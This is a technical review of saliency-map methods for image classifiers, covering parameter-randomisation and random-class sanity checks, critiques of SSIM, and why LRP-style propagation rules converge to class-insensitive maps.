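The official AttnLRP library for transformers, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers (LXT)*, includes an explicit but slow implementation of the rules. A faster approach changes the derivative at each activation function, attention step and normalisation, runs ordinary backpropagation once and multiplies the result by the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this approach and describes it as equivalent to the epsilon rule up to a rescaling of each layer.

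## Do the maps change when the model or the class changes?

Two experiments test how much the finished map depends on the whole network, which the rule at a single unit doesn't tell us. In one, researchers replace trained weights with random ones and check whether the map changes. In the other, they keep the network the same and compute the map for a different class. Most of the six methods did badly in both, but researchers disagree about what the first experiment measures.

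### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the parameter randomisation test. They computed a map for a trained network, gave some of its layers new random weights and computed the map again. In the cascading version, they started at the output and randomised one layer or block after another until no learned weights remained. In the independent version, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained. Their networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 steps, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

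They compared the maps using SSIM, rank correlation and a measure of edge directions. Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it twice, once with the signs of the pixel values and once without.

The small network shows how a map can fail this test. Suppose we change the weights leading to the logit from (4, 2, −1) to (3, −1, −2). The hidden activations are still (1, 0, 3), so the logit falls from 1 to −3.

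| Rule | Original map | Map with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −5) | (1, −5) |
| z-rule | (6, −5) | (2, −5) |
| Deconvnet | (2, −4) | (3, −3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (4, −4) | (3, −3) |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | (2.67, −2.67) | (−8, 8) |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | (1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| Excitation backpropagation, plain | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The last four maps keep their pattern and change only in scale or sign. Guided backpropagation uses only unit 1 in both cases, and the two LRP maps are the original maps times −3. Software usually stretches a map to full brightness before displaying it, so a change of scale is invisible. The gradient and z-rule maps change because unit 3 now contributes more. With so few units, the result depends on the weights drawn. If unit 3 had received a positive weight, all seven maps would have changed.

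On Inception v3, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did. For guided backpropagation, Adebayo and colleagues reported "no change regardless of model degradation". They also give the example of a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. The guided backpropagation maps from the trained network and a completely random version of it were virtually indistinguishable.

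The claim that the maps do not change at all is too strong. Sixt and colleagues obtained different guided backpropagation maps when they repeated the test, and confirmed that a bug in the original implementation had kept the maps identical for early layers. A correct implementation could not keep them identical, because the last step of the backward pass multiplies the signal by the first layer's weights. If unit 1 of the small network had weights (−1, 3), it would still output 1, but the guided backpropagation map would be (−4, 12) instead of (4, −4). The bug may also have affected the X-ray example, since every layer of the second network was random.

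The result for the later layers still holds after the correction. When Sixt and colleagues randomised only the last layer of VGG-16, the guided backpropagation map stayed the same. The result also agrees with the single-layer experiments of Nie and colleagues.

### Why a picture can survive random weights

For gradient times input, the measures in the original test gave conflicting results. After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, the map still showed the outline of the bird in the picture. SSIM and the rank correlation without signs also indicated that the map resembled the original, but the rank correlation with signs dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

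Multiplying by the input explains the difference. Adebayo and colleagues kept a picture fixed, replaced its gradient with random numbers and found that the picture's structure dominated the product. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, because the background pixels are zero and the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. In a ReLU network the z-rule equals gradient times input, so its maps behave the same way. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a similar result for LRP on VGG-16, where a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised. A modified LRP, which the paper calls CLRP, removed much of the bird's structure.

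Even the plain gradient can show edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a uniform region, the same positions are active for every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the active positions change, so the edge appears in the map.

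In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones. The guided backpropagation maps did change this time, as expected, because training had set every layer differently. They still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could have mistaken them for maps from a network that had learned to recognise digits.

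### All six methods

Adebayo and colleagues had found a clear failure only for guided backpropagation and for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Sixt and colleagues extended the test to all six methods. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, to cover deep and shallow networks, with and without skip connections. They computed the maps for 200 validation images and randomised the weights from the last layer down.

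Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole map, as it does for LRP in the small network. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher SSIM. This is fair for the two methods they name, Deep Taylor decomposition and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. All the pixels in each of those maps share the sign of the logit, so the sign does not show where the evidence lies.

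Some methods produced maps that barely changed (SSIM stayed close to 1) even after some of VGG-16's convolutional layers were randomized, while the other methods' maps did change. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

Sixt and colleagues tested a version of composite LRP that uses the z-rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, its maps changed when the weights changed, but the new weights seemed only to brighten or darken whole areas of the picture. The fine detail within each area stayed the same.

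### Explaining a different class

For their second test, Sixt and colleagues kept the trained weights and computed one map for the correct class and another for a random class. The small network's table also illustrates this test, because the weights (3, −1, −2) could be those of a second class using the same hidden units.

For methods in the first group, the two maps were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the rest, SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. In their conference talk, Sixt and colleagues sorted the methods by whether they respond to the deeper layers, and the backpropagation methods on their list divide as follows:

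| Insensitive to deeper layers: SSIM near 1 | Sensitive to deeper layers: SSIM from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Gradient |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | LRP, z-rule |
| Excitation backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
| PatternAttribution | SmoothGrad |
| Deconvnet | DeepLIFT |
| Guided backpropagation | |
| RectGrad | |

RectGrad is related to guided backpropagation but keeps only the largest signals in the backward pass. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference picture. It was the only modified backpropagation method to pass, if the z-rule counts as a gradient method. Sixt and colleagues trace the failures to the repeated multiplication of layer matrices in the backward pass.

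Their clearest example is a photograph of a cat and a dog. They used LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 to explain two logits of VGG-16, "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel", and scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference between the maps, which measures absolute pixel differences, was 0.000371. The two maps look identical, even though each should highlight a different animal.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because the standard datasets mostly contain one object per picture. A map that ignores the class still highlights that object, so a viewer has no reason to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues were among those who had noticed when they added the contrast to excitation backpropagation. A later comparison by Rebuffi and colleagues supports the finding for excitation backpropagation without the contrast.

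### Noise and SSIM

Binder and colleagues, most of whom had helped to develop LRP, object that a low SSIM does not show that a map is informative. For a patch at the same place in two maps *A* and *B*, SSIM is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_A + v_B} ,$$

where *m* is the average of the patch, *v* its variance, *c* the covariance between the two patches, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. Binder and colleagues prove that if the averages are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected size of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Random noise meets this condition, so a map that contains nothing else gets the best possible score.

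Adding noise also improves the score of a map that contains a signal. Suppose a method does not depend on the randomised layers, so its map is the same before and after randomisation, with a variance and covariance of 0.04. SSIM is then 1. If the method adds independent noise with a variance of 0.12 to each map, the covariance stays at 0.04 but both variances rise to 0.16. Ignoring the small constants, SSIM drops to 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. The method then appears to depend on the randomised weights, although it still does not.

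To calibrate their measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet pictures with random masks. The average SSIM was 0.00027. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so sharply from one pixel to the next that they statistically resemble noise. Binder and colleagues think this resemblance explains why the gradient does so well on the test.

Other measures have the same problem. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps. Before computing the mean squared difference, they divide each map by the root of its mean squared value, so two unrelated maps that each average zero differ by 2. The gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in their experiments. For the gradient, a value near 2 could mean that the map changed completely or that it was mostly noise to begin with.

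Blank areas push the score in the opposite direction, because both fractions equal 1 in a patch where both maps are blank. A map with large blank areas can therefore score high even if its few bright pixels change, which may have raised some of the scores near 1. Blank areas cannot explain the cat and dog result, where the difference between whole maps was close to zero.

### What a faithful map should keep

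The test also relies on the assumption that random weights in the upper layers should change the map thoroughly. Binder and colleagues argue that a good map should keep some of its structure. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so the pixel should stay irrelevant whatever weights the upper layers have.

They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to layer 12 and randomising the rest with five different seeds. In composite LRP maps, the outline of a fish, a golf flagstick and the features of a face stood out both before and after randomisation, while a lake, grass and bare skin stayed irrelevant. When they explained the activations at layer 12 directly, without any classifier, the same uniform surfaces already had little relevance.

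A second argument concerns activations that are large to begin with. Suppose every unit in a group of *n*ₗ strong units is at least *K* times as active as every unit in a group of *n*ₛ weak ones, and all of them feed a unit above through random weights with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right) .$$

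Units 3 and 1 of the small network have activations of 3 and 1, which gives a probability of about 10%. Large activations therefore tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random, so methods that follow contributions will tend to mark the same places. This advantage shrinks when weak units are common, and with nine weak units for every strong one, the probability rises to 25%. Binder and colleagues estimated this probability from the actual activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 and report that it was generally low.

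The theorem covers a single unit and concerns the size of contributions. The random weights still determine whether each strong unit raises or lowers the logit, so a faithful signed map could mark the same places with many of the signs reversed. This is one reason Binder and colleagues consider the test especially misleading when researchers discard the signs.

Skip connections are a further complication because they carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated strongly with the original ones. The LRP map also barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. A completely different map would have been misleading, since the network had hardly changed.

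These arguments give good reasons to expect some similarity, but no estimate of how much. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights and that the test can detect whether it responds at all. They object to using the test to rank methods whose maps do respond. They put this more mildly in the published version than in their first draft, writing that the test "can be overinterpreted" as a primary criterion.

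### Signs and tasks

According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly had already criticized discarding signs in 2018, showing that integrated gradients fails the cascading test without them and passes with them. The original results agree, since the signed rank correlation fell to zero immediately. The signed result is the relevant one for the z-rule and gradient times input, because their signs separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

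The result of such a test can also depend on what the network has to learn. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built pictures that contain more than one object, such as a shape and a digit. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, and compared their maps with those of a random network. The trained networks' maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the random network's maps. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer one over the other based on this kind of test.

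Their result is consistent with the failures of guided backpropagation because the two experiments change different parts of the network. A network trained to name digits can learn lower layers that do not respond to the shape, and guided backpropagation will show this because its maps depend on those layers. The lower layers, and therefore the map, stay the same when only the last layers change, as in the first steps of the cascading test, or when only the class changes. Guided backpropagation can thus reveal which objects a network has learned to detect without revealing which of them it used for a particular class.

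Binder and colleagues also cite Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021), who found that the same method could perform very differently on the test when they varied the network and the task.

### Which objections reach the second test

Most of this criticism is aimed at randomised weights. The random-logit test keeps the trained network, so only some of the objections apply to it:

| Objection | Does it apply to the random-logit test? |
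|---|---|
| Noise lowers SSIM | Yes, a noisy map can differ between classes without being informative |
| Pixels that the lower layers ignore should stay irrelevant | Yes, both logits use the same lower layers |
| Large activations stay important under random weights | Not directly, because the weights to both logits are trained |
| Skip connections preserve much of the network's output | No, the network has not changed |
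| A partly random network is unlike any that people use | No, the network is the trained one |
| The result depends on the task | Yes, a picture with one object may contain no separate evidence for the second class |
| Comparisons without signs hide changes | Yes, if the same pixels support one class and oppose the other |

The noise objection weakens the case for the gradient but does not defend the methods that failed, because noise lowers SSIM and so cannot have produced their scores near 1. The argument about ignored pixels partly defends those methods, since two good maps should agree about the lake and the grass. But it does not explain why their maps also agree on the pixels that the network responds to, where two classes should usually need different evidence.

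The dependence on the task is harder to dismiss. In a photograph of a single bird, the logits for two species may rely on many of the same feathers. A random class will often be much less similar, and the picture may contain nothing that the network treats as evidence for it. A method that distributes only positive contributions must still assign its relevance somewhere, and the active units are on the bird. This explanation does not work for the cat and dog photograph, where each class has its own animal and the maps were still the same. That is a single photograph, but Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with their zebra and elephant.

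### Repairing the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) keeps the principle that a map should respond to the network's parameters but changes how to measure that response. Its first version of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), Smooth MPRT, uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Fluctuations that average out would then raise the gradient's score less.

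Their second version, Efficient MPRT, drops the similarity score. It randomises all the parameters at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. This avoids the weakness of SSIM, but a map can become more complex and still depend very little on the last layers. Guided backpropagation might benefit from this measure, since Nie and colleagues found that its maps show more of the background when the convolutional layers are random.

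Hedström and colleagues report that both versions made the test more reliable, and they revisited it in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Neither version replaces the random-logit test, because both change the network but not the class being explained.

The original test is still used, including on other kinds of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests to networks that draw boxes around objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascading test to a vision transformer and compares the maps by the absolute value of their rank correlation. The correlation was low, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test cannot support that conclusion, because a map of random noise would also have had a low correlation.

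## Why many maps depend little on later layers

LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 produced almost the same map for VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" logits, although the network computes them with different weights. Sixt and colleagues trace this similarity to the backward pass. Under the z+ rule, every layer mixes the relevance it receives from the layer above, and after enough layers the mixture is nearly the same regardless of where the relevance started.

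### Three layers of mixing

One backward step of the z+ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix. Each column belongs to one unit and lists the fractions of its relevance that go to the units below, so no entry is negative and each column adds up to 1. Suppose a network has two units in every layer and every step uses the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} .$$

One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, (1, 0), and another with all its relevance on the second, (0, 1). Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 0 if the vectors are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way.

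| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.9968 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

Each step preserves the total but shrinks the difference between the two units to a fifth of its previous size, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After three layers, a viewer could not tell the two results apart.

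When a product of such matrices has fully converged, it has rank 1 and all its columns point in the same direction. It can then be written as *c*γᵀ, so multiplying it by any starting vector *v* gives *c* times the number γᵀ*v*. The layers above can therefore change the size and sign of the map, but not its pattern. This is why randomising the last layer sometimes only reversed a map's sign.

Conservation does not cause the convergence. If the entries 0.6 and 0.4 become 1.5 and −0.5, the columns still add up to 1, but the difference between the units doubles at every step. After one layer, the two results have a cosine similarity of −0.6, so they move apart. The z-rule allows negative entries such as −0.5. In a ReLU network it equals gradient times input, and the gradient does not converge.

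### The theorem

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = \bar c\,\gamma^{T} ,$$

if the matrices have bounded size and no zero columns, and if they settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Non-negative columns are at right angles only if no row has a positive entry in both. For the z+ rule, this would mean that two units send their relevance to entirely different units below. The identity matrix, for example, passes each unit's relevance straight down and never mixes it.

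The proof uses the widest angle between any two columns of the matrix product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix turns each column into a weighted sum of the old columns, with no negative weights. The new columns therefore lie within the cone that the old ones span, so the widest angle can't grow. It must converge, and Sixt and colleagues show that its limit can be above zero only in the cases they exclude.

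The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, whereas VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights. To estimate how quickly convergence occurs, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The product of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast to a single direction, reaching it, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed this only slightly. However, the simulation treated each 3 × 3 convolution as acting on a single position, so it did not account for the number of layers relevance needs to spread across the image.

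Fully connected layers satisfy the theorem's conditions under the z+ rule. The w²-rule and zᴮ-rule also produce matrices with no negative entries, so the argument covers Deep Taylor decomposition down to the pixels. It also covers excitation backpropagation, which uses the same fractions. The map still depends on the picture and on training, because the fractions contain the activations and the direction *c* depends mostly on the trained layers near the pixels.

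### Convolutions converge locally first

A convolution mixes the channels at each position immediately but spreads relevance between positions only gradually. A 1 × 1 convolution does not spread it between positions at all. Suppose there are two positions with two channels each, and the matrix *A* acts on each position separately. If the left position starts with (3, 0) and the right with (0, 1), applying *A* repeatedly brings them towards (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The split between channels then no longer depends on the starting values, but the left position still has three times as much relevance as the right.

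A 3 × 3 convolution also sends relevance to neighbouring positions, so the balance between positions eventually becomes fixed. This takes longer on a large grid. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 positions, so three such convolutions can carry relevance from the centre to every edge. Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole image in this stage.

### Measuring the convergence

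Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC) to measure how quickly real networks lose information about the starting vector. They replace the relevance at a chosen layer with a random vector and propagate it down through the network using the method's own rule. They repeat this with a second random vector and compute the cosine similarity between the two results at each layer below. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images, which gave 1,000 convergence paths per method.

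In convolutional layers, they compare the vectors separately at each position and report the median. A value near 1 therefore shows that the balance between channels has become fixed, but the two results may still differ in how bright each region is. They could also have measured convergence by computing the singular values of the whole matrix product, but that would have taken too much computation.

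| Method | Convergence |
|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | Among the fastest; median above 0.999999 even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network |
| PatternNet | Among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | Slower, but still exponential |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | Converges |
| LRP, α = 5, β = 4 | Considerable on ResNet-50, weaker on VGG-16 |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation, RectGrad | Converge |
| LRP, z-rule | Does not converge |
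| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

Apart from the z-rule and DeepLIFT, the methods generally reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. These include Deconvnet and guided backpropagation, which the theorem does not cover. Both set negative signals to zero, so their backward pass is not a fixed chain of matrices. For these two methods, Sixt and colleagues cite an analysis by Nie and colleagues, which describes the map as a partial reconstruction of the image.

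There is no proof for PatternAttribution either, but there is a good explanation for PatternNet. Its formula for a pattern multiplies a unit's weights by the covariance matrix of the unit's inputs. Repeating this multiplication would turn any vector towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, and even one multiplication turns the patterns towards it. In nearly every layer of VGG-16, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second largest, so one direction dominated.

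PatternAttribution multiplies each pattern entry by the corresponding weight. Sixt and colleagues found no result that settles what happens to the product, so they measured it. One direction dominated more strongly in the products than in the plain weights, and in some layers the dominant directions of neighbouring matrices were aligned, which strengthens the effect. These findings make the measured convergence plausible but do not show that every set of patterns must produce it.

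### How much negative relevance is enough?

The alpha-beta rule has negative entries whenever β is above zero, so the theorem does not apply to α = 2, β = 1. A rough calculation suggests why this setting still converges. Suppose each unit has *n* inputs whose contributions are equal in size and random in sign, and two starting vectors have the same total. Each layer then multiplies the difference between the vectors by about (α + β)/√*n*. With 512 inputs, this factor is 0.13 for α = 2, β = 1 and 0.40 for α = 5, β = 4. Real contributions are neither equal nor independent, but the estimate shows how positive and negative entries can average out in a wide layer.

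Sixt and colleagues similarly found in simulations with random matrices that the products still converged if the negative entries had a small enough weight. This led them to test α = 5, β = 4 on VGG-16, which weakened the convergence but also produced noisier maps. None of the α and β settings they tested gave a clean map that clearly depended on the later layers.

DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference picture, shows more precisely what negative relevance has to do. It keeps positive and negative relevance in separate vectors, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻. In a linear layer, the positive part is

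$$r_l^{+} = m_{>0} \odot \left( (W_l^{+})^{T} r_{l+1}^{+} + (W_l^{-})^{T} r_{l+1}^{-} \right) ,$$

where *m* selects the units whose activation is higher than for the reference, and *W*⁺ and *W*⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. The second term turns negative relevance into positive relevance when it passes through a negative weight. The rule for *r*⁻ works in the same way, so the two parts keep influencing each other.

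Sixt and colleagues then removed this exchange, so that *r*⁺ used only the positive weights and *r*⁻ only the negative ones. The positive part now passes only through non-negative matrices, and the negative part in effect does too, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The altered DeepLIFT converged as quickly as LRP with α = 1, β = 0, although numerical problems made the measure drop to zero in the first layers of ResNet-50. This is their best evidence for the cause, because changing only how the signs interact made a method converge that had not converged before.

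### Are the ReLU masks to blame?

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* had offered a different explanation two years earlier. It attributed the effect to the ReLU masks and max-pooling positions, which are the same for every class, so relevance reaches the same units and pixels whichever logit it starts from. It ruled out the first-order approximation in Deep Taylor decomposition as the cause, since adding higher-order terms would not change the rules.

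Sixt and colleagues describe this as a claim that *missing* masks and pooling positions cause the problem, and reject it. The original argument is closer to the opposite, that LRP maps depend too much on the masks and positions. Neither version explains the results. Guided backpropagation fails even though it uses both the masks and the pooling positions, so their absence can't be the reason. The gradient uses the same masks and positions for every class, yet its map changes with the class.

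Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. They compared each of three rules that pass back only positive values with a version that also passes back negative values. They used VGG-16 throughout, so the masks and pooling positions stayed the same. For each image, they correlated the edge directions in the map for the highest-scoring class with those in the map for the lowest-scoring class.

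They also played the pointing game in two ways on pictures with several kinds of object. In the ordinary game, each object gets the map for its own class. In the restricted game, the map for the highest-scoring class is used for every object. If a method ignores the class, the two games should give similar results.

| Rule | Negative values | Correlation between classes | Ordinary game, % | Restricted game, % |
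|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Blocked | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Gradient | Passed on | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| RectGrad | Blocked | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| RectGrad, modified | Passed on | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| LRP, z+ rule (gamma rule with γ → ∞) | Blocked | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| LRP, z-rule | Passed on | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |

Blocking negative values raised the correlation to 0.99 in all three pairs. Noise could explain part of the lower correlations, but not the pointing results. Using the map for the correct class instead of the top class raised the gradient's score by 7.6 points and guided backpropagation's by only 1.2, so the gradient maps contained real information about the class.

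The shared masks may still account for some of the remaining similarity, since even the z-rule's maps correlated at 0.59. Khakzar and colleagues also found that gradient maps for different classes looked alike on many pictures.

A more recent explanation is based on the size of the relevance values. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, also write LRP as a product of matrices whose columns add up to 1. For the alpha-beta rule, they derive limits on the total positive and negative relevance that depend on β and the number of layers but not on the size of the weights. If β is zero and the relevance starts at 1, the total stays between 0 and 1. They argue that these limits explain why LRP responds little to randomised weights. But the limits do not determine which units receive the relevance. A matrix that swaps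 two units satisfies the same limits as one that leaves them in place, and the two give different maps.

### Cause and symptom

Composite LRP avoids some of the convergence. Sixt and colleagues sent random relevance vectors through the composite from their randomisation test, which uses α = 1 and α = 2 in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the vectors stayed distinct through the fully connected layers, where the composite uses the z-rule, and began to align in the convolutional layers. Because convolutions converge locally first, changing the weights in the upper layers could still brighten or darken whole regions of the map. These regional differences may be enough to show which of two animals in an image supports a class.

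ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, so this composite uses the z-rule for one step. Average pooling then gives every position the same backward signal, and the convolutions on the small 7 × 7 grid mix the positions. The composite did not prevent convergence across the whole image in ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues did not test composites that use the gamma rule.

Contrastive LRP leaves the propagation rule alone and subtracts a second map,

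$$R_{\text{contrast}} = \max\left(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}\right) ,$$

where *R* is the ordinary map for a class and *R*_dual is a map for its opposite. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* gives two ways to compute the second map. One divides the class's score equally among all the other classes and propagates it from there. The other reverses the sign of the weights leading to the class's logit, as contrastive excitation backpropagation does. The two maps have the same total because LRP conserves relevance, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction.

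For pictures containing zebras and elephants, plain LRP marked both animals whichever class it explained, while both contrastive versions marked only the animal of that class. For a picture of a toyshop, plain LRP also gave almost identical maps for eight units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. With the contrast, one map picked out a toy lion, another a gorilla and another a panda.

Subtraction can recover the difference between two classes even after their results have nearly converged. With the matrix *A*, the results for the two classes after three layers are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.008, −0.008), and setting the negative value to zero leaves (0.008, 0). Scaled to full brightness, this becomes (1, 0), which points to the unit where the first class started. The two results have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 but still differ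 by about 1.6% of their length, and the contrast displays only that difference.

Sixt and colleagues are right that contrastive LRP doesn't fix the underlying problem, because the layers still average away most of what distinguishes the classes. The contrast works as long as the remaining difference is larger than rounding errors and provides useful information about the class. In a deep enough network, the differences between classes could also converge to a common pattern, as the maps do.

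Improvements in the finished map were also uneven. When the developers of contrastive LRP replaced a 9 × 9 patch around the map's brightest pixel, the class's activation on VGG-16 fell by 0.371 with plain LRP and by 0.384 and 0.391 with the two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation, which barely depends on the class, did better than all three, with a drop of 0.448.

Contrastive excitation backpropagation subtracts before the relevance reaches the lower layers, so the part that all classes share has already cancelled. With the matrix *A*, the vector (1, −1) becomes (0.2, −0.2) and then (0.04, −0.04), so it shrinks but keeps its direction. Sixt and colleagues nevertheless predict, but did not test, that the maps would become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers. The example suggests that shrinking alone would not make them insensitive, because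 software rescales the map, but further mixing in larger layers might.

### Alignment with the picture

The rank-1 theorem explains why different starting vectors end in the same direction, but not why that direction tends to look like the image. Zheng and colleagues address this with a theory that covers guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, and Deep Taylor decomposition. They define alignment as the cosine similarity between a map *R* and an image *x*.

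They group the methods under what they call the negative filtering rule. Such a rule starts from ordinary backpropagation and sets some terms to zero, in a way that makes the returning signal agree more closely with the activations of the layer it reaches. If *a* holds those activations, *r* is the signal from above and *F* is the filter, the condition is

$$\langle a,\; F(WM)\,r \rangle \; > \; \langle a,\; WM\,r \rangle ,$$

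where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. In the small network, the gradient (3, −5) gives 1 with the picture (2, 1), and the guided backpropagation map (4, −4) gives 4. Dropping the negative signal from unit 3 raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.32.

The fit is less exact for the z+ rule. Zheng and colleagues describe this rule as a filter that keeps positive weights, followed by a normalising factor that they ignore because software rescales the finished map. But that factor is a unit's output divided by its positive contributions, so it differs between units, and rescaling the whole map cannot undo those differences. In the small network, the factor is 1/2 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 3.

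Their first theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and random weights that favour no direction. With enough filters, any negative filtering rule approximately reproduces the input image. This extends the theorem of Nie and colleagues beyond guided backpropagation and Gaussian weights.

In a deeper network, the signal from above is no longer independent of the activations, so a second theorem covers the lower layers. It shows that if the units' weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long, a signal proportional to the hidden activations produces a map at least as well aligned with the picture as a random signal does.

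The active units of the small network happen to satisfy the conditions, since their weight vectors, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are at right angles and equally long. Using their activations, 1 and 3, as the signal gives 1 × (1, −1) + 3 × (1, 1) = (4, 2), which is twice the picture. A signal of 1 at both units gives (2, 0), with an alignment of 0.89. Alignment in one layer therefore improves alignment in the next, which Zheng and colleagues call a cascade.

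They tested the cascade on VGG-16 by using a modified rule in the upper layers and the gradient below, then extending the modified rule downwards. The maps aligned more closely with the picture as more layers used the modified rule. This alignment was much stronger with random weights than with trained ones, whose weight vectors were further from perpendicular to each other and varied more in length. When they sent a trained layer's activations back directly, maps from lower layers had already lost colour, but only those from higher layers lost the background. The theorems therefore describe maps from a trained network only approximately.

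Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that the maps show the information a network uses, not a score for each pixel. To test this, they scaled guided backpropagation maps to the range of ordinary pixels and fed them back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network had classified the original picture correctly more often when its evidence for the decision barely changed than when it changed greatly. A large change could therefore be a useful warning sign of a wrong classification, but the result doesn't establish that the network used everything in the map. The map resembles an edge drawing of the picture, so the test may partly measure how well the network recognises such drawings.

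### Removed weights and small activations

Zheng and colleagues also tried to show that their theory predicts the maps better than earlier accounts. They argue that if the rank-1 account were right, no change to the upper layers could affect the map. To test this, they set most weights to zero instead of randomizing them, keeping 0.25% of the inputs in fully connected layers and only the first row and column of each convolution's kernel. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights had left them largely intact.

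This shows that some changes above the map do alter it, which doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem excludes zero columns and columns at right angles, and removing most of the weights makes both more likely. Local convergence is another possible explanation. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs, from 512 channels at 7 × 7 positions, and 0.25% of them is about 63. Many positions may then receive little or no relevance, and the convolutions below can't restore it everywhere. Random weights still reach every position. The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation or RectGrad, so the experiment can't test it on those methods.

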